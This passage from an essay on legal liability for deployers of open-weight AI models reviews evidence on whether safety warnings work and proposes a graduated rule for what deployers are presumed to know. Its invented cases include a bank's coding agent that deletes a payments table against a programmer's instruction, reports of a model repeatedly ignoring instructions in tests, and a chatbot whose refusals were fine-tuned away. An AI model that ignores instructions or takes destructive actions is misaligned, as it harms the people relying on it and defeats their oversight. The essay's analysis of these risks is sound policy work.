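Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK*, reviewed studies of regulatory warnings about medicines. Targeted prescribing fell by an average of 47% after letters and 13% after drug bulletins, according to a summary by Ryan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*. But letters announcing that a product was being withdrawn, after which prescribing fell by 78%, raised the average for letters considerably. Prescribing fell by 34% after letters that restricted a drug's use or changed its approved purpose and also recommended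 some action. The developer of an open-weight model can't produce the effect of a withdrawal, because deployers can keep using the copies they have.

The typical warning probably has less effect than even the 34% suggests. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* used controls to compare prescribing trends before and after advisories on a wide range of drugs in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US between 2009 and 2015, and found effects that varied but were modest on average. AusDoc's *Why doctors may pay scant attention to medicine safety warnings*, which appears to describe the same research, gives an average fall of 6%. That figure is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary warning than the British average, because researchers who choose individual warnings to study may favour the dramatic ones.

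Ryan and colleagues also summarise two reviews that counted how often warnings worked. In a 2020 review of 72 studies, 39% found the warnings effective, 36% found that doctors had partly followed them, and 17% found them ineffective. A 2025 review covered 103 intended results of 31 European letters, such as lower prescribing or better knowledge of a side effect. The letters had a large effect on 29% of these results and little or no effect on 23%.

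The effect of a warning depends partly on what it recommends. Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed American drug warnings and found that some had strong, immediate effects, while many had delayed effects or none. Advice to avoid a drug in particular groups of patients often reduced its use, especially when the advice was specific, but advice to monitor patients more closely had little effect. A recommendation of "appropriate monitoring" in a model card is the kind of advice that doctors tended to ignore.

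Changing what doctors prescribe doesn't always make patients healthier. In seven studies of health outcomes, Weatherburn and colleagues found that the harms the warnings were meant to prevent fell by an average of 10%, while unintended outcomes rose by 7%. After the US Food and Drug Administration warned that the anti-smoking drug varenicline might have psychiatric effects, prescriptions fell in the health system for American veterans and dropped by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* concluded that the decline among veterans may have harmed public health, presumably because fewer smokers got help quitting. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it switched off its intake chatbot after reading that it might omit symptoms, and patients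 then waited much longer to see anyone.

### Doctors who knew and didn't act

Ryan and colleagues surveyed 277 family doctors and 219 community pharmacists in Ireland. Nearly all knew that sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause birth defects. But only 30% of the doctors and 50% of the pharmacists said they had identified the patients concerned and put a note on their records after a 2018 letter about the drug. Among those who recalled receiving letters and acting on them, 17% of doctors and 42% of pharmacists said they had acted on every one.

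Some of the doctors may have had good reasons, such as having already dealt with the problem, and some said it was unclear whether they or the hospital specialist were responsible. The figures are also self-reported, and only 6% of the doctors invited took part. Those who replied were probably more interested in drug safety than the rest, so the true rates could be worse.

Lack of time was the most common obstacle for the doctors, and 93% wanted an alert in the patient's electronic record when they were about to prescribe. Some evidence suggests that reaching people at that moment helps. *Effect of drug utilization reviews on the quality of in-hospital prescribing* evaluated two hospital programmes. In one, sending doctors the prescribing criteria and the overall results had no significant effect. In the other, pharmacists also spoke to doctors during treatment, and doctors more often chose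 a drug suited to the patient's condition. However, the choice of drug combinations got worse in all the hospitals.

The closest equivalent for a model would be a warning that appears when an engineer gives the agent access to a payments table or the hospital first connects the model to patient records. An email with a link to the model card is more like circulating the criteria.

### Chemical hazards at work

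Employers who use dangerous chemicals must generally keep safety data sheets, which describe each chemical's hazards and how to handle it. In a 1993 study of American manufacturing workers, Kolp and colleagues found that literate workers understood only about 60% of the health and safety information in sample sheets. The air-conditioning technician in the California refrigerant case also had trouble understanding his data sheet.

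Many workers also misunderstand hazard symbols, which are meant to be easier to understand. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes South African research in which more than half of workers recalled only three of 12 warning symbols. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran on 11 symbols. Only two symbols met the American standard, which requires 85% of people to interpret a symbol correctly. About 88% of the cleaners understood the symbol for flammable substances, but only 25% understood the one for skin irritants, which they probably encounter at work.

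Both studies examined symbols rather than whole data sheets, and the Tehran sample was small. Still, these workers had an advantage over most deployers, because the symbols are standardised internationally. Model cards have no standard symbols for "omits symptoms" or "ignores instructions", and an IT manager has to work out what each developer means by its test scores.

### Which comparison fits a deployer best

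Doctors who receive safety letters are the closest match to downstream deployers. They have training, they choose products for other people, and they often learn about a danger after they have started using the product. They also receive more messages than they have time to read.

The comparison overstates how easily open-weight developers can warn deployers. A drug company can post a letter to every registered doctor, but a developer has no list of deployers. In the five-step example, 70% delivery may be realistic for a hospital that downloads weights from the developer's own page, but it looks far too high for the homework firm, which rents a modified model from a host.

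However, acting on a warning may be easier for a deployer than for a doctor, who has to remember it whenever a patient needs the drug. The hospital can add a check for long interviews once, and its software can apply it to all 50,000 patients a year. For the same reason, one missed warning can affect all of them.

### Does anyone read model cards?

No published study seems to have measured how many deployers open a model card before using the model. Download counts don't measure this, since a program can load a model without displaying the card.

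Interview evidence is mildly encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang et al., 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners, who complained about missing information and gaps between claimed and actual performance. They wouldn't have noticed these problems unless they sometimes looked for them. But 12 people who agreed to be interviewed can't show what most deployers do, and people who look up a model's accuracy don't necessarily read about its hazards.

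Deployers often have no warning to read. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 model cards and found that 96% lacked information on bias, risks and limitations. About a third of the models counted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* had no card.

*What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) describes an experiment that added detailed model cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation. The new cards were associated with a moderate rise in weekly downloads. This suggests that some people read them, or at least found the models more appealing with a full page of text. It doesn't show that anyone used the models more safely. If better documentation attracts more deployers and few of them act on the warnings, total harm could rise.

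In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues asked 30 people for feedback on standard model cards and on versions that let them explore the model's behaviour. Their feedback can show which format people find useful, but not whether it reduces harm from the models they later deploy.

A host could run a better experiment fairly easily by showing half of the people renting a model a specific warning with a recommended setting and showing the other half the usual page. It could count how many in each group changed the setting, then test samples of the deployed systems for the failure described in the warning. Until someone publishes a trial like this, claims that model cards prevent accidents will depend on analogies with warnings given to doctors and chemical workers.

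### How users of Composer 2 lost sight of Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours, a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and found "kimi-k2p5" in the model's identifier. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception.

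Moonshot AI did not complain, and said in a statement the next day, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and confirms that Fireworks AI ran the model during part of its training. Dataconomy quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling the original omission "a miss".

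The developer and Cursor both knew what Composer 2 was built on, but Cursor did not pass this information on to its more than one million daily users.

Outside evaluations of Kimi K2.5 would have been only partly useful to those users, even if they had known to look them up. Cursor's Lee Robinson estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Cursor did the rest of the training, so its own tests of the finished model would be more informative than Moonshot AI's model card. If Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor used about three times the original training compute, far above the one-third threshold at which European guidelines treat a modifier as a developer.

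Warnings are easily lost when a customer rents a model. Yuskeselieva (2026) points out in *Beyond the source code* that someone who uses a model through a host never downloads it or encounters its licence file. The licence terms still exist, but the customer has to look for them. The same is true of a model card. A marketplace that sells access to many hosts can add another company between the customer and these documents.

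Licences could help keep a model's name attached to products built on it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause from the earlier Kimi K2 licence that requires large commercial products to display "Kimi K2" prominently to users. Moonshot AI presumably wanted credit, but customers who saw the name would also know which warnings to look for. Kimi K2.5 had attribution terms too, and Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor met them. The Kimi K3 licence also requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement with Moonshot AI, which would give the company a known contact at each of those hosts for sending warnings.

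### What happens to licence notices

Licence notices are the best available evidence of how reliably people pass on text with a model, because many licences require them to pass on the notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. It focuses on three common licences that allow almost any use but require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice.

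Most notices were already missing from the models. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues then examined 2,104 links between models that had both and applications using them. The model's notice appeared in the application in 121 cases (5.75%).

This figure probably exaggerates how careless people are. The search matched only the notice's exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, so it would have missed a paraphrase. Many applications also fetch a model from Hugging Face when they run rather than including a copy, and their developers may not have thought they were redistributing anything. The study covered public code on GitHub, so it doesn't measure what happens at commercial hosts. Safety warnings might be passed on more often than copyright notices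 because people care more about them, or less often because few licences require it.

The difference between GitHub and Hugging Face is more encouraging. Among the applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both a licence text and a copyright notice of their own. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that this is because GitHub users expect to find a licence file at the top of a project, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label on the model's page. If hosts automatically copied a standard file of known hazards to every derivative and showed it to everyone renting the model, warnings might reach more people than if each modifier had to remember to pass them on.

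### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring businesses to disclose information to the public usually fail. For a disclosure law to work, legislators have to choose the right information, businesses have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think each step is hard and that all of them rarely succeed together.

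They also object to the quantity of disclosure. A single disclosure can be too long to absorb, and people meet so many that even short ones pile up. Legislators keep requiring more because disclosure looks cheap and offends hardly anyone, and these requirements can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it.

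One could reply that deployers have more reason and ability than ordinary consumers to read warnings. They choose models as part of their work, often employ engineers, and may have to pay if something goes wrong. Reading a model card can also help a hospital protect 50,000 patients, whereas a consumer reads a contract to protect one person.

This reply is strongest on whether people understand a warning and much weaker on whether they act on it. Nearly all the Irish doctors knew the main danger of valproate, while most shoppers never opened the document. But many of those doctors did nothing to the patient's record. Expertise doesn't give anyone more time or determine whose job it is to respond.

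Experts also read for what interests them. Cursor clearly has the skill to assess a model. According to its technical report, it chose Kimi K2.5 by comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding, how well they tracked changing information and how efficiently they ran. None of these is a test of hazards. But Cursor also tested whether Composer 2 followed users' rules and left code alone when it should. Those tests improve the product and also address the hazard that worries the bank. A deployer is probably most attentive to warnings about failures its customers would notice.

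Many deployers have much less expertise than Cursor. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that some companies selling services directly to customers, perhaps including small British businesses, won't have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The three people at the homework firm may understand a warning about weakened refusals and still be unable to retrain the model or see how the host has changed it. Companies with more staff have more documents to read. DoorDash, which uses 25 Chinese model families, would have at least that many sets to follow, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe this kind of accumulation.

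Their objection is therefore weaker for deployers, but it still applies. It is a good reason to distrust a law that only requires longer model cards, but it doesn't justify letting a developer withhold a failure rate it has already measured. Publishing the rate takes so little effort that the warning is worthwhile even if few deployers use it, and outside testers, hosts and insurers may read it too.

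### What a warned deployer can do

Even an attentive deployer can act on a warning only if it controls something that affects the harm. This differs among the four hazards.

| Hazard | What the deployer can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A failure hurts the deployer's users, as at the hospital | Have a nurse check long interviews, or choose a model with a lower tested omission rate | The nurse may see only the summary, or nobody may have tested the alternatives. |
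| A failure hurts outsiders, as at the bank | Remove the agent's access to live data, require approval for changes and keep backups | Programmers may approve commands without reading them. |
| The deployer's users misuse the model, as at the homework firm | Filter messages, watch for repeated attempts and suspend accounts | Pupils may find wording that the filter misses. |
| The deployer itself misuses the model | Nothing that it wants to do | Only other people can prevent the harm. |

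Limiting access is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. If the bank's agent has no permission to change the payments tables, it can't delete them. The hospital can't protect itself this way, because its model needs access to what patients say to write a useful summary. The hospital has to catch errors afterwards or use a model that makes fewer.

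Filtering suits the homework firm, which can screen messages without changing the model's weights. Monitoring helps less with a single disastrous error. If the agent deletes a table, an alert afterwards comes too late to prevent the deletion, though it may shorten the disruption. Monitoring works better against a campaign of abuse that a pupil writes over several evenings.

Choosing another model can remove a specific hazard entirely, but only if somebody has tested the alternatives for it. If a hospital replaces a model that has a published omission rate with one that nobody has tested, it may end up with a larger problem that it doesn't know about. Deployers could easily make this mistake, because a model card that discloses a hazard makes its model look worse than one whose card discloses nothing.

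A warning can't stop a deployer who intends harm, such as the attacker who used a DeepSeek model against South Korean financial institutions. In the five-step calculation, such a deployer has zero chance of acting on the warning, so the total is zero however clear the warning is. A published test of hacking ability may even help a criminal choose a model.

The developer can withhold the weights or delay their release, and a host can cut off an attacker who rents the model. If the attacker has a private copy, neither can stop the attacker from running it, and the published warning can reduce harm only if potential victims respond by fixing their security flaws before the attacker finds them.

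## How much to presume, and of whom

Many deployers will never read the warnings about their models, so courts will have to decide which unread warnings to count against them. The choice of rule affects all three invented deployers. Suppose each has an accident on 1 December 2026.

- The hospital's model leaves chest pain out of the summary of a long interview, and the patient suffers a serious injury. The model card gave the omission rate for long interviews, but an automated script fetched the weights and nobody opened the card.
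- The homework firm's chatbot writes a campaign of abuse because a pupil asks for one. Fine-tuning had removed most of the model's refusals, and its four-line page didn't mention this.
- The bank's coding agent deletes a payments table after a programmer told it not to. The press had reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, but nobody at the bank had read this.

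### Five rules

A court could treat a deployer as knowing only what it actually knew. No deployer would then be liable for missing a document, which is attractive for someone like the retired teacher. But suppose a second hospital's IT manager reads the card and has a nurse check long interviews on weekdays only. If a patient comes to harm on a Saturday, this hospital may be liable because it knew of the danger, while the first hospital, which never opened the card, would not be. The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't make the first hospital liable either, because it suspected nothing.

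If deployers were presumed to know only what the model card and licence say, they would have a short, definite reading list that usually comes with the weights. But the developer decides what those documents say. Unless Z.AI has added Irregular's finding to its card, the bank would count as unaware of it in December, even though AsiaOne and Pogorelec had both reported it in English by 30 October.

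Official evaluations would add a check on the developer by institutes that don't sell models, and there are few enough institutes for a bank to follow them all. However, Irregular is a private company, so the bank would still escape the presumption. Official coverage is also incomplete. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. CAISI has published tests of several such models anyway, but these tests concentrate on security and wouldn't help the hospital.

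A court could instead presume that deployers know everything that has been published, much as the Fifth Circuit did with asbestos manufacturers. This would end arguments about which documents count, and no deployer could benefit from looking in the wrong place. But the retired teacher would be presumed to know about a blog post within hours of its publication.

The last option is to presume that a deployer knows whatever its own reasonable testing would have shown. This covers modified models and unpublished hazards. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a submission from an American consumer group, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) argue that anyone able to deploy a complex model, especially commercially, should have or obtain the means to vet it. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, also recommends technical validation and human review, partly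 because a company that runs its own copy may have no promise from the developer to cover its losses.

Under this rule, the hospital would escape even though the exact failure rate was in a file on its own server, because a trial on 40 typical intake forms would very probably have revealed no omissions. A workable rule therefore has to cover both reading and testing.

### The argument for a presumption

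The case for charging deployers with published hazards has four premises:

1. Somebody published the hazard where deployers look.
2. Reading about it costs little compared with the harm.
3. The deployer controls how it uses the model.
4. Liability will make deployers read.

If all four premises are true, a deployer that missed the warning has little excuse, and holding it responsible should prevent some accidents. But each premise can be disputed.

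Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that once weights are public, there is no practical way to alert all well-meaning users to harms that emerge later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large disparities in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. A deployer therefore can't assume that every developer ran the same tests before release.

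The developer doesn't know who is running its model, but a deployer usually knows which model it runs and can search for it by name. Searching by name works for the hospital and the bank, but it works badly for the homework firm, because the modifier made up the name of the firm's model.

Language is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. When 日本時事新聞 reported the Japanese evaluation of GLM-5.3, its headline gave the model's name in Latin letters, so an Ohio bank searching for that name could find the article and translate it. A report that gave the name only in Japanese characters would be harder for the bank to find, and a court should allow for that.

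Reading about hazards costs about the same however many people use the model, which is hard on small deployers. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year and prevents an average of 50 cents of harm per user. It would then prevent $25,000 of harm to the hospital's 50,000 patients, but only $300 of harm to a homework firm's 600 pupils. The cost test would excuse the firm because it exposes few people to harm, not because it is poor.

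The firm no longer has that excuse if the harm is serious enough. It should read the published tests if doing so would prevent more than $1.67 of harm per pupil (the $1,000 cost divided by 600 pupils), which seems quite possible for a chatbot that children use unsupervised. A host could also reduce the cost to $2 per customer by preparing one summary of the tests for 500 customers.

A company with many models has to read more. At $1,000 per model family, the reading for DoorDash's 25 Chinese families would cost $25,000 a year, which a company that size can afford. It could also use fewer models. A language model can do some of the searching and translating, but someone still has to check for results it missed or invented.

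Conflicting reports are harder to deal with than long ones. Suppose that one test puts the hospital's omission rate at one in 10,000, with an expected loss of $25,000 a year, and another puts it at one in 1,000, with a loss of $250,000. If *w* is the probability that the second test is right, a $40,000 check by a nurse is worthwhile when

*w* × $250,000 + (1 − *w*) × $25,000 > $40,000

This is true whenever *w* is more than about 7%, so the hospital can't defend itself by saying it believed the more reassuring test, unless it had very good reason to dismiss the other. If the check cost $200,000, *w* would have to exceed 78%, and the disagreement would be a much better excuse. A deployer should be responsible for knowing that the reports conflict, but not for guessing which is right.

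**Control over use.** *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices, which for a deployer include the model's data, tools and permissions. The essay compares this to drink-driving law, which applies to drivers but in many states also makes bars liable for serving visibly drunk customers who later hurt someone.

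The warning that the model drops symptoms is useful even though the hospital can't retrain the model, because the hospital can have a nurse check the summaries.

A better objection is that control doesn't prove the deployer knew about the danger. Control may also make specific knowledge unnecessary. Everyone at the bank should know that an agent with permission to delete a table might delete one. A court could find the bank careless for granting that permission, and wouldn't have to decide whether anyone should have read about Irregular's tests. The presumption matters more at the hospital, where staff who know only that models omit things can't tell which interviews need checking.

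For a deployer with little money, the weakest premise is that liability will make it read. Suppose the homework firm has assets of $20,000, and there is a 2% chance that its model has a hazard leading to a $500,000 award. Even if reading were certain to save the firm from liability, it would save an average of only 2% × $20,000 = $400. The firm therefore has no financial reason to spend $1,000 on reading, although its victims could lose far more than it owns.

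Ramakrishnan discusses the same problem for developers facing catastrophic claims. He argues that a negligence rule gives them better incentives than strict liability, because a company that takes care has some chance of owing nothing. In this example, though, even guaranteed protection isn't worth the cost. Insurers or hosts could require the firm to read the warnings as a condition of doing business.

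The presumption can be justified without this premise, because courts also have to decide who should bear a loss that has already happened. It seems fairer to put that loss on the firm that chose the model than on a child who had no say. But this fairness argument gives no reason to expect fewer accidents.

### Why a developer might prefer not to test

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes how liability can discourage safety research. People who fell ill after exposure to a chemical had to produce scientific evidence that the chemical could cause their illness. The manufacturer was in the best position to do the research, but if it did none, there was often no evidence to use against it. If it did the research and found a danger, it created evidence for the people suing it. At the time, more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

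Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from ones that nobody has paid to answer. For example, scientists can't ethically give people a suspected poison to see whether it causes cancer, but a manufacturer can run a basic animal study. Courts made the injured person bear the consequences of both kinds of ignorance. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) adds that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that liability depends on.

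Ramakrishnan expects similar behaviour from AI developers. A developer can use its test records to show that it was careful, but claimants can use the same records to prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars face these incentives too, but regulators push them to test. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of blame can still increase what a jury awards.

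Charging deployers with published findings could help by reducing the developer's share of the loss. Suppose a patient suffers a $500,000 injury, with these invented probabilities and shares:

| What the developer does | Chance of proving the claim | Developer's share | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 20% | 60% | $60,000 |
| Publishes a test, and courts don't charge deployers with it | 80% | 60% | $240,000 |
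| Publishes a test, and courts charge deployers with it | 80% | 30% | $120,000 |

The presumption halves the cost of publishing, but it is still cheaper not to test. Publishing would be cheaper only if the warning also prevented more than half of the injuries, which is unlikely given the evidence on warnings.

The result changes if the patient can prove her claim without the developer's test. Wagner wrote about diseases that appear decades after exposure, and notes that causation is typically much easier to prove when harm is immediate. The hospital can compare its chatbot's transcript with the summary, and the bank may be able to see in its logs exactly which command deleted the table. If such evidence raises the chance of proof without a published test to 50%, an untested model costs the developer $150,000 on average, and publishing becomes the cheaper choice under the presumption. Not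 testing is still a good strategy for the developer where harm is hard to trace, as with a cyberattack that used a private copy of the weights.

The presumption should have more effect on a developer that already has a worrying result than on one deciding whether to run the test. The first has already paid for the test, and hiding the result risks punitive damages if it comes out in court. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer harms someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or didn't hire independent investigators. He doubts that even this would be enough, and wants the law to require testing before anyone gets hurt.

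### Vague, overlong and missing warnings

A vague disclaimer shouldn't shift much blame to deployers, because it should count only for what a reasonable reader would learn from it. A developer could instead list 600 specific failures in no particular order. Each entry might be accurate and useful to somebody, but a hospital would struggle to find the one about omitted symptoms. The presumption that a deployer knows about a serious hazard should therefore weaken as the warning gets harder to find. A developer can protect itself by listing the most serious failures first and grouping the rest by use.

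Presuming that deployers know published findings could also lead them to avoid well-documented models. Suppose the hospital can choose between two models that omit symptoms equally often. The first has a model card giving the omission rate, so the hospital must spend $4,000 a year checking long interviews. The second has no card. If courts presume that the hospital knows only what is on the card, the second model is cheaper and legally safer, although patients are worse off without the checks.

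One answer is to treat missing documentation as a reason to inquire. Before using the second model for patient intake, the hospital would have to ask the developer about omissions, look for outside tests or run its own. If it did none of these, it would have to prove that a reasonable inquiry would have found nothing, much as a California patient who sues late must.

The rule can be limited to hazards that could cause serious harm in the deployer's own use. Without that limit, nearly every deployer would have to inquire into nearly everything, because missing documentation is normal. The hospital should ask about omitted symptoms, but it needn't ask whether anyone has tested the model's ability to write poetry.

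Even then, the hospital might win by proving that 40 trial forms would probably have shown no omissions. For rare failures, it makes more sense to look at how the hospital chose the model. If a suitable documented model was available and the hospital picked one that nobody had tested for patient intake, that choice may have been careless. A court can find that it was without presuming that the hospital knew how often its chosen model left information out.

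### Should the risk fall first on the deployer or the developer?

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) would put liability for open-source AI "first and foremost" on the deployer who adapts it for a specific purpose. It distinguishes risks from people trying to manipulate the system from risks due to changes outside anyone's control. Its example is a parking garage with a camera that reads number plates. The developer should provide an update if the country changes its plates, but the garage should bear the loss if a driver uses a fake plate to get in.

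A pupil who tricks the homework chatbot resembles the driver with the fake plate, so the firm would be responsible. The hospital's missing symptoms fit the analogy less well because no patient manipulated the chatbot. If the cause was a lack of long interviews in the training data, the reasoning points towards the developer. Kretschmer and colleagues also argue that developers should escape liability only if they sufficiently disclose their inputs, such as training data, a condition few open-weight developers would meet.

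The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would hold whoever runs a model responsible for everything it does, regardless of what they knew or could have found out. This rule would be simple to apply, and a company couldn't avoid responsibility by switching to an open model. But a hospital would owe the same amount whether the developer had published the omission rate or hidden it.

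Others favour holding deployers liable mainly because they fear that holding developers liable would hurt open models. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, Reason quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for other people's misuse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a similar complaint about later proposals in several states. This is a serious concern when the harm comes from misuse or unforeseeable modifications, but it is a poor reason to excuse a developer that measured a failure in its own unmodified model and left it off the model card.

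The case for putting developers first is that they have the information. According to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's draft bill, developers have "functionally exclusive" access to training data, test results and control mechanisms, and they use contracts to move liability to companies with little ability to test or protect the model. The draft would cancel any contract term requiring someone else in the chain to cover a developer's liability under the bill.

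The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) supports the complaint about contracts. It examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties about quality and accuracy. Anthropic's terms at the time required business customers to cover it against almost any claim arising from their access. The institute concluded that small companies couldn't negotiate and probably didn't know how much risk they were accepting.

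Those terms are three years old and mostly concern hosted services. An open-weight developer usually has no negotiated contract with the deployer, but a licence that disclaims liability can have a similar effect. Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content* gives an example from copyright. A deployer typically can't see what an open-weight model was trained on, yet may bear the risk if the developer used protected works without permission. With a closed model, the deployer may at least have a contractual claim against the developer.

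Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different facts. The deployer knows who its users are, what the model can access and what happens after an error, while the developer knows what it trained and what its unpublished tests found. A court can presume that the hospital knew a published omission rate without excusing the developer for an unsafe design. If the developer hid a test result, it can be held responsible for that, but this doesn't excuse the hospital for ignoring six summaries that left out chest pain.

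### A graduated rule

A better rule than any of the five would adjust how much knowledge it presumes according to how severe the harm is, what resources the deployer has, how specific the finding is and how long it has been public. The more severe the harm, the further the deployer should have to search for findings about it.

| Worst plausible harm | What to read | How often | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
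| Annoyance or small losses, as with a recipe app | The model card, the licence and any linked original card | At installation and after updates | A quick trial |
| Serious harm to one person, as at the hospital or the homework firm | Also official evaluations and reports that a search for the model's name would find | Every two to four weeks | The main use and the likeliest misuse |
| Harm to many people or very large losses, as at the bank | Also private evaluators' reports, trade press and security bulletins | Weekly | The deployer's own restrictions, at greater length |

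A deployer's resources should matter mainly because they affect what it can notice. The bank already pays people to read bulletins, so one more report adds little work. The homework firm could check for reports less often and rely on a decent summary from its host. But a lack of money should not excuse it from trying a few abusive prompts before selling a chatbot for children.

A deployer should be presumed to know a finding only if it is specific enough to change what a careful deployer would do. A vaguer finding can at most require the deployer to search further. The deployer should also have time to find the report and respond, so the bank would be responsible for Irregular's finding from about 5 November.

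The strength of the presumption could vary too. If a clear, specific warning came with the weights, the deployer shouldn't be able to rebut the presumption by proving that nobody read it. For any other report, the deployer should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that a careful search would have missed it, for instance because the host's page was offline or the report used a different name for the model.

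The main drawback is uncertainty. Garcia and colleagues want duties to reflect a company's resources, risks and openness, but they stress that unclear rules hurt small organisations most, because large ones can afford to work out what the rules mean. They propose more lenient liability for certified open models, while developers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

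A regulator could similarly publish a reading and testing schedule for deployers, like the one above. A deployer that followed it and kept a dated log would not be liable for missing a more obscure report. The log would also prove what the deployer had read, which could discourage it from keeping one. The protection should therefore also cover a deployer that found a hazard and took a sensible precaution, even if the precaution failed.

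### What each rule means for the three accidents

| Rule | Hospital | Homework firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not charged, because nobody read the card | Not charged | Not charged |
| Card and licence | Charged with the omission rate | Charged with four unhelpful lines | Charged with the model's hacking ability, but not with ignored instructions |
| Those plus official evaluations | The same | The same | More detail on hacking, but nothing on ignored instructions |
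| Everything published | Charged with the omission rate | Charged with research showing that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but with no result for this model | Charged with Irregular's finding |
| Its own reasonable testing | Probably not charged, because a short test would miss the failure | Charged, because 20 requests would reveal it | Depends on how often the agent breaks rules, which nobody has published |
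| Graduated rule | Charged with the omission rate | Charged with the loss of refusals | Charged with Irregular's finding |

The table covers only knowledge, and each claimant would still have to prove the other elements of negligence.

The hospital is the easiest of the three cases to judge. The warning was specific, it came with the weights, and long interviews were easy to check. Negligence has never required conscious wrongdoing, though someone who thinks blame should require it might still object.

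The homework firm's case is harder to judge. The firm looks careless even though its founders had no useful warning and may have known nothing about fine-tuning, because they were selling to children and could have tried 20 nasty requests in an afternoon. One could reasonably argue that the modifier, who made the change, should pay, and that three people selling school exercises can't be expected to behave like a testing laboratory. The firm would have a good defence if the abuse had required an elaborate trick that a short test would have missed.

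In the bank's case, it is debatable whether the finding was specific enough, because the press reported it without a rate. A cautious judge might presume only that the bank had reason to test, then ask what a few weeks of testing would have shown. A stricter judge might say that a bank giving an agent access to payment systems shouldn't need a precise rate before adding an approval step. The second view is more convincing here because the possible loss was large and the bank could have restricted the agent the same day.

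The retired teacher's case is probably the most divisive. Because bad advice could seriously harm a child, the graduated rule would require her to read the model card, search for reports every month and test the model with some risky questions. She might shut down the service instead, and parents would lose free advice that may have been mostly good. People who put the injured child first will accept that loss, while those who value free services run by amateurs will want her to have a lighter duty than a company offering the same service.
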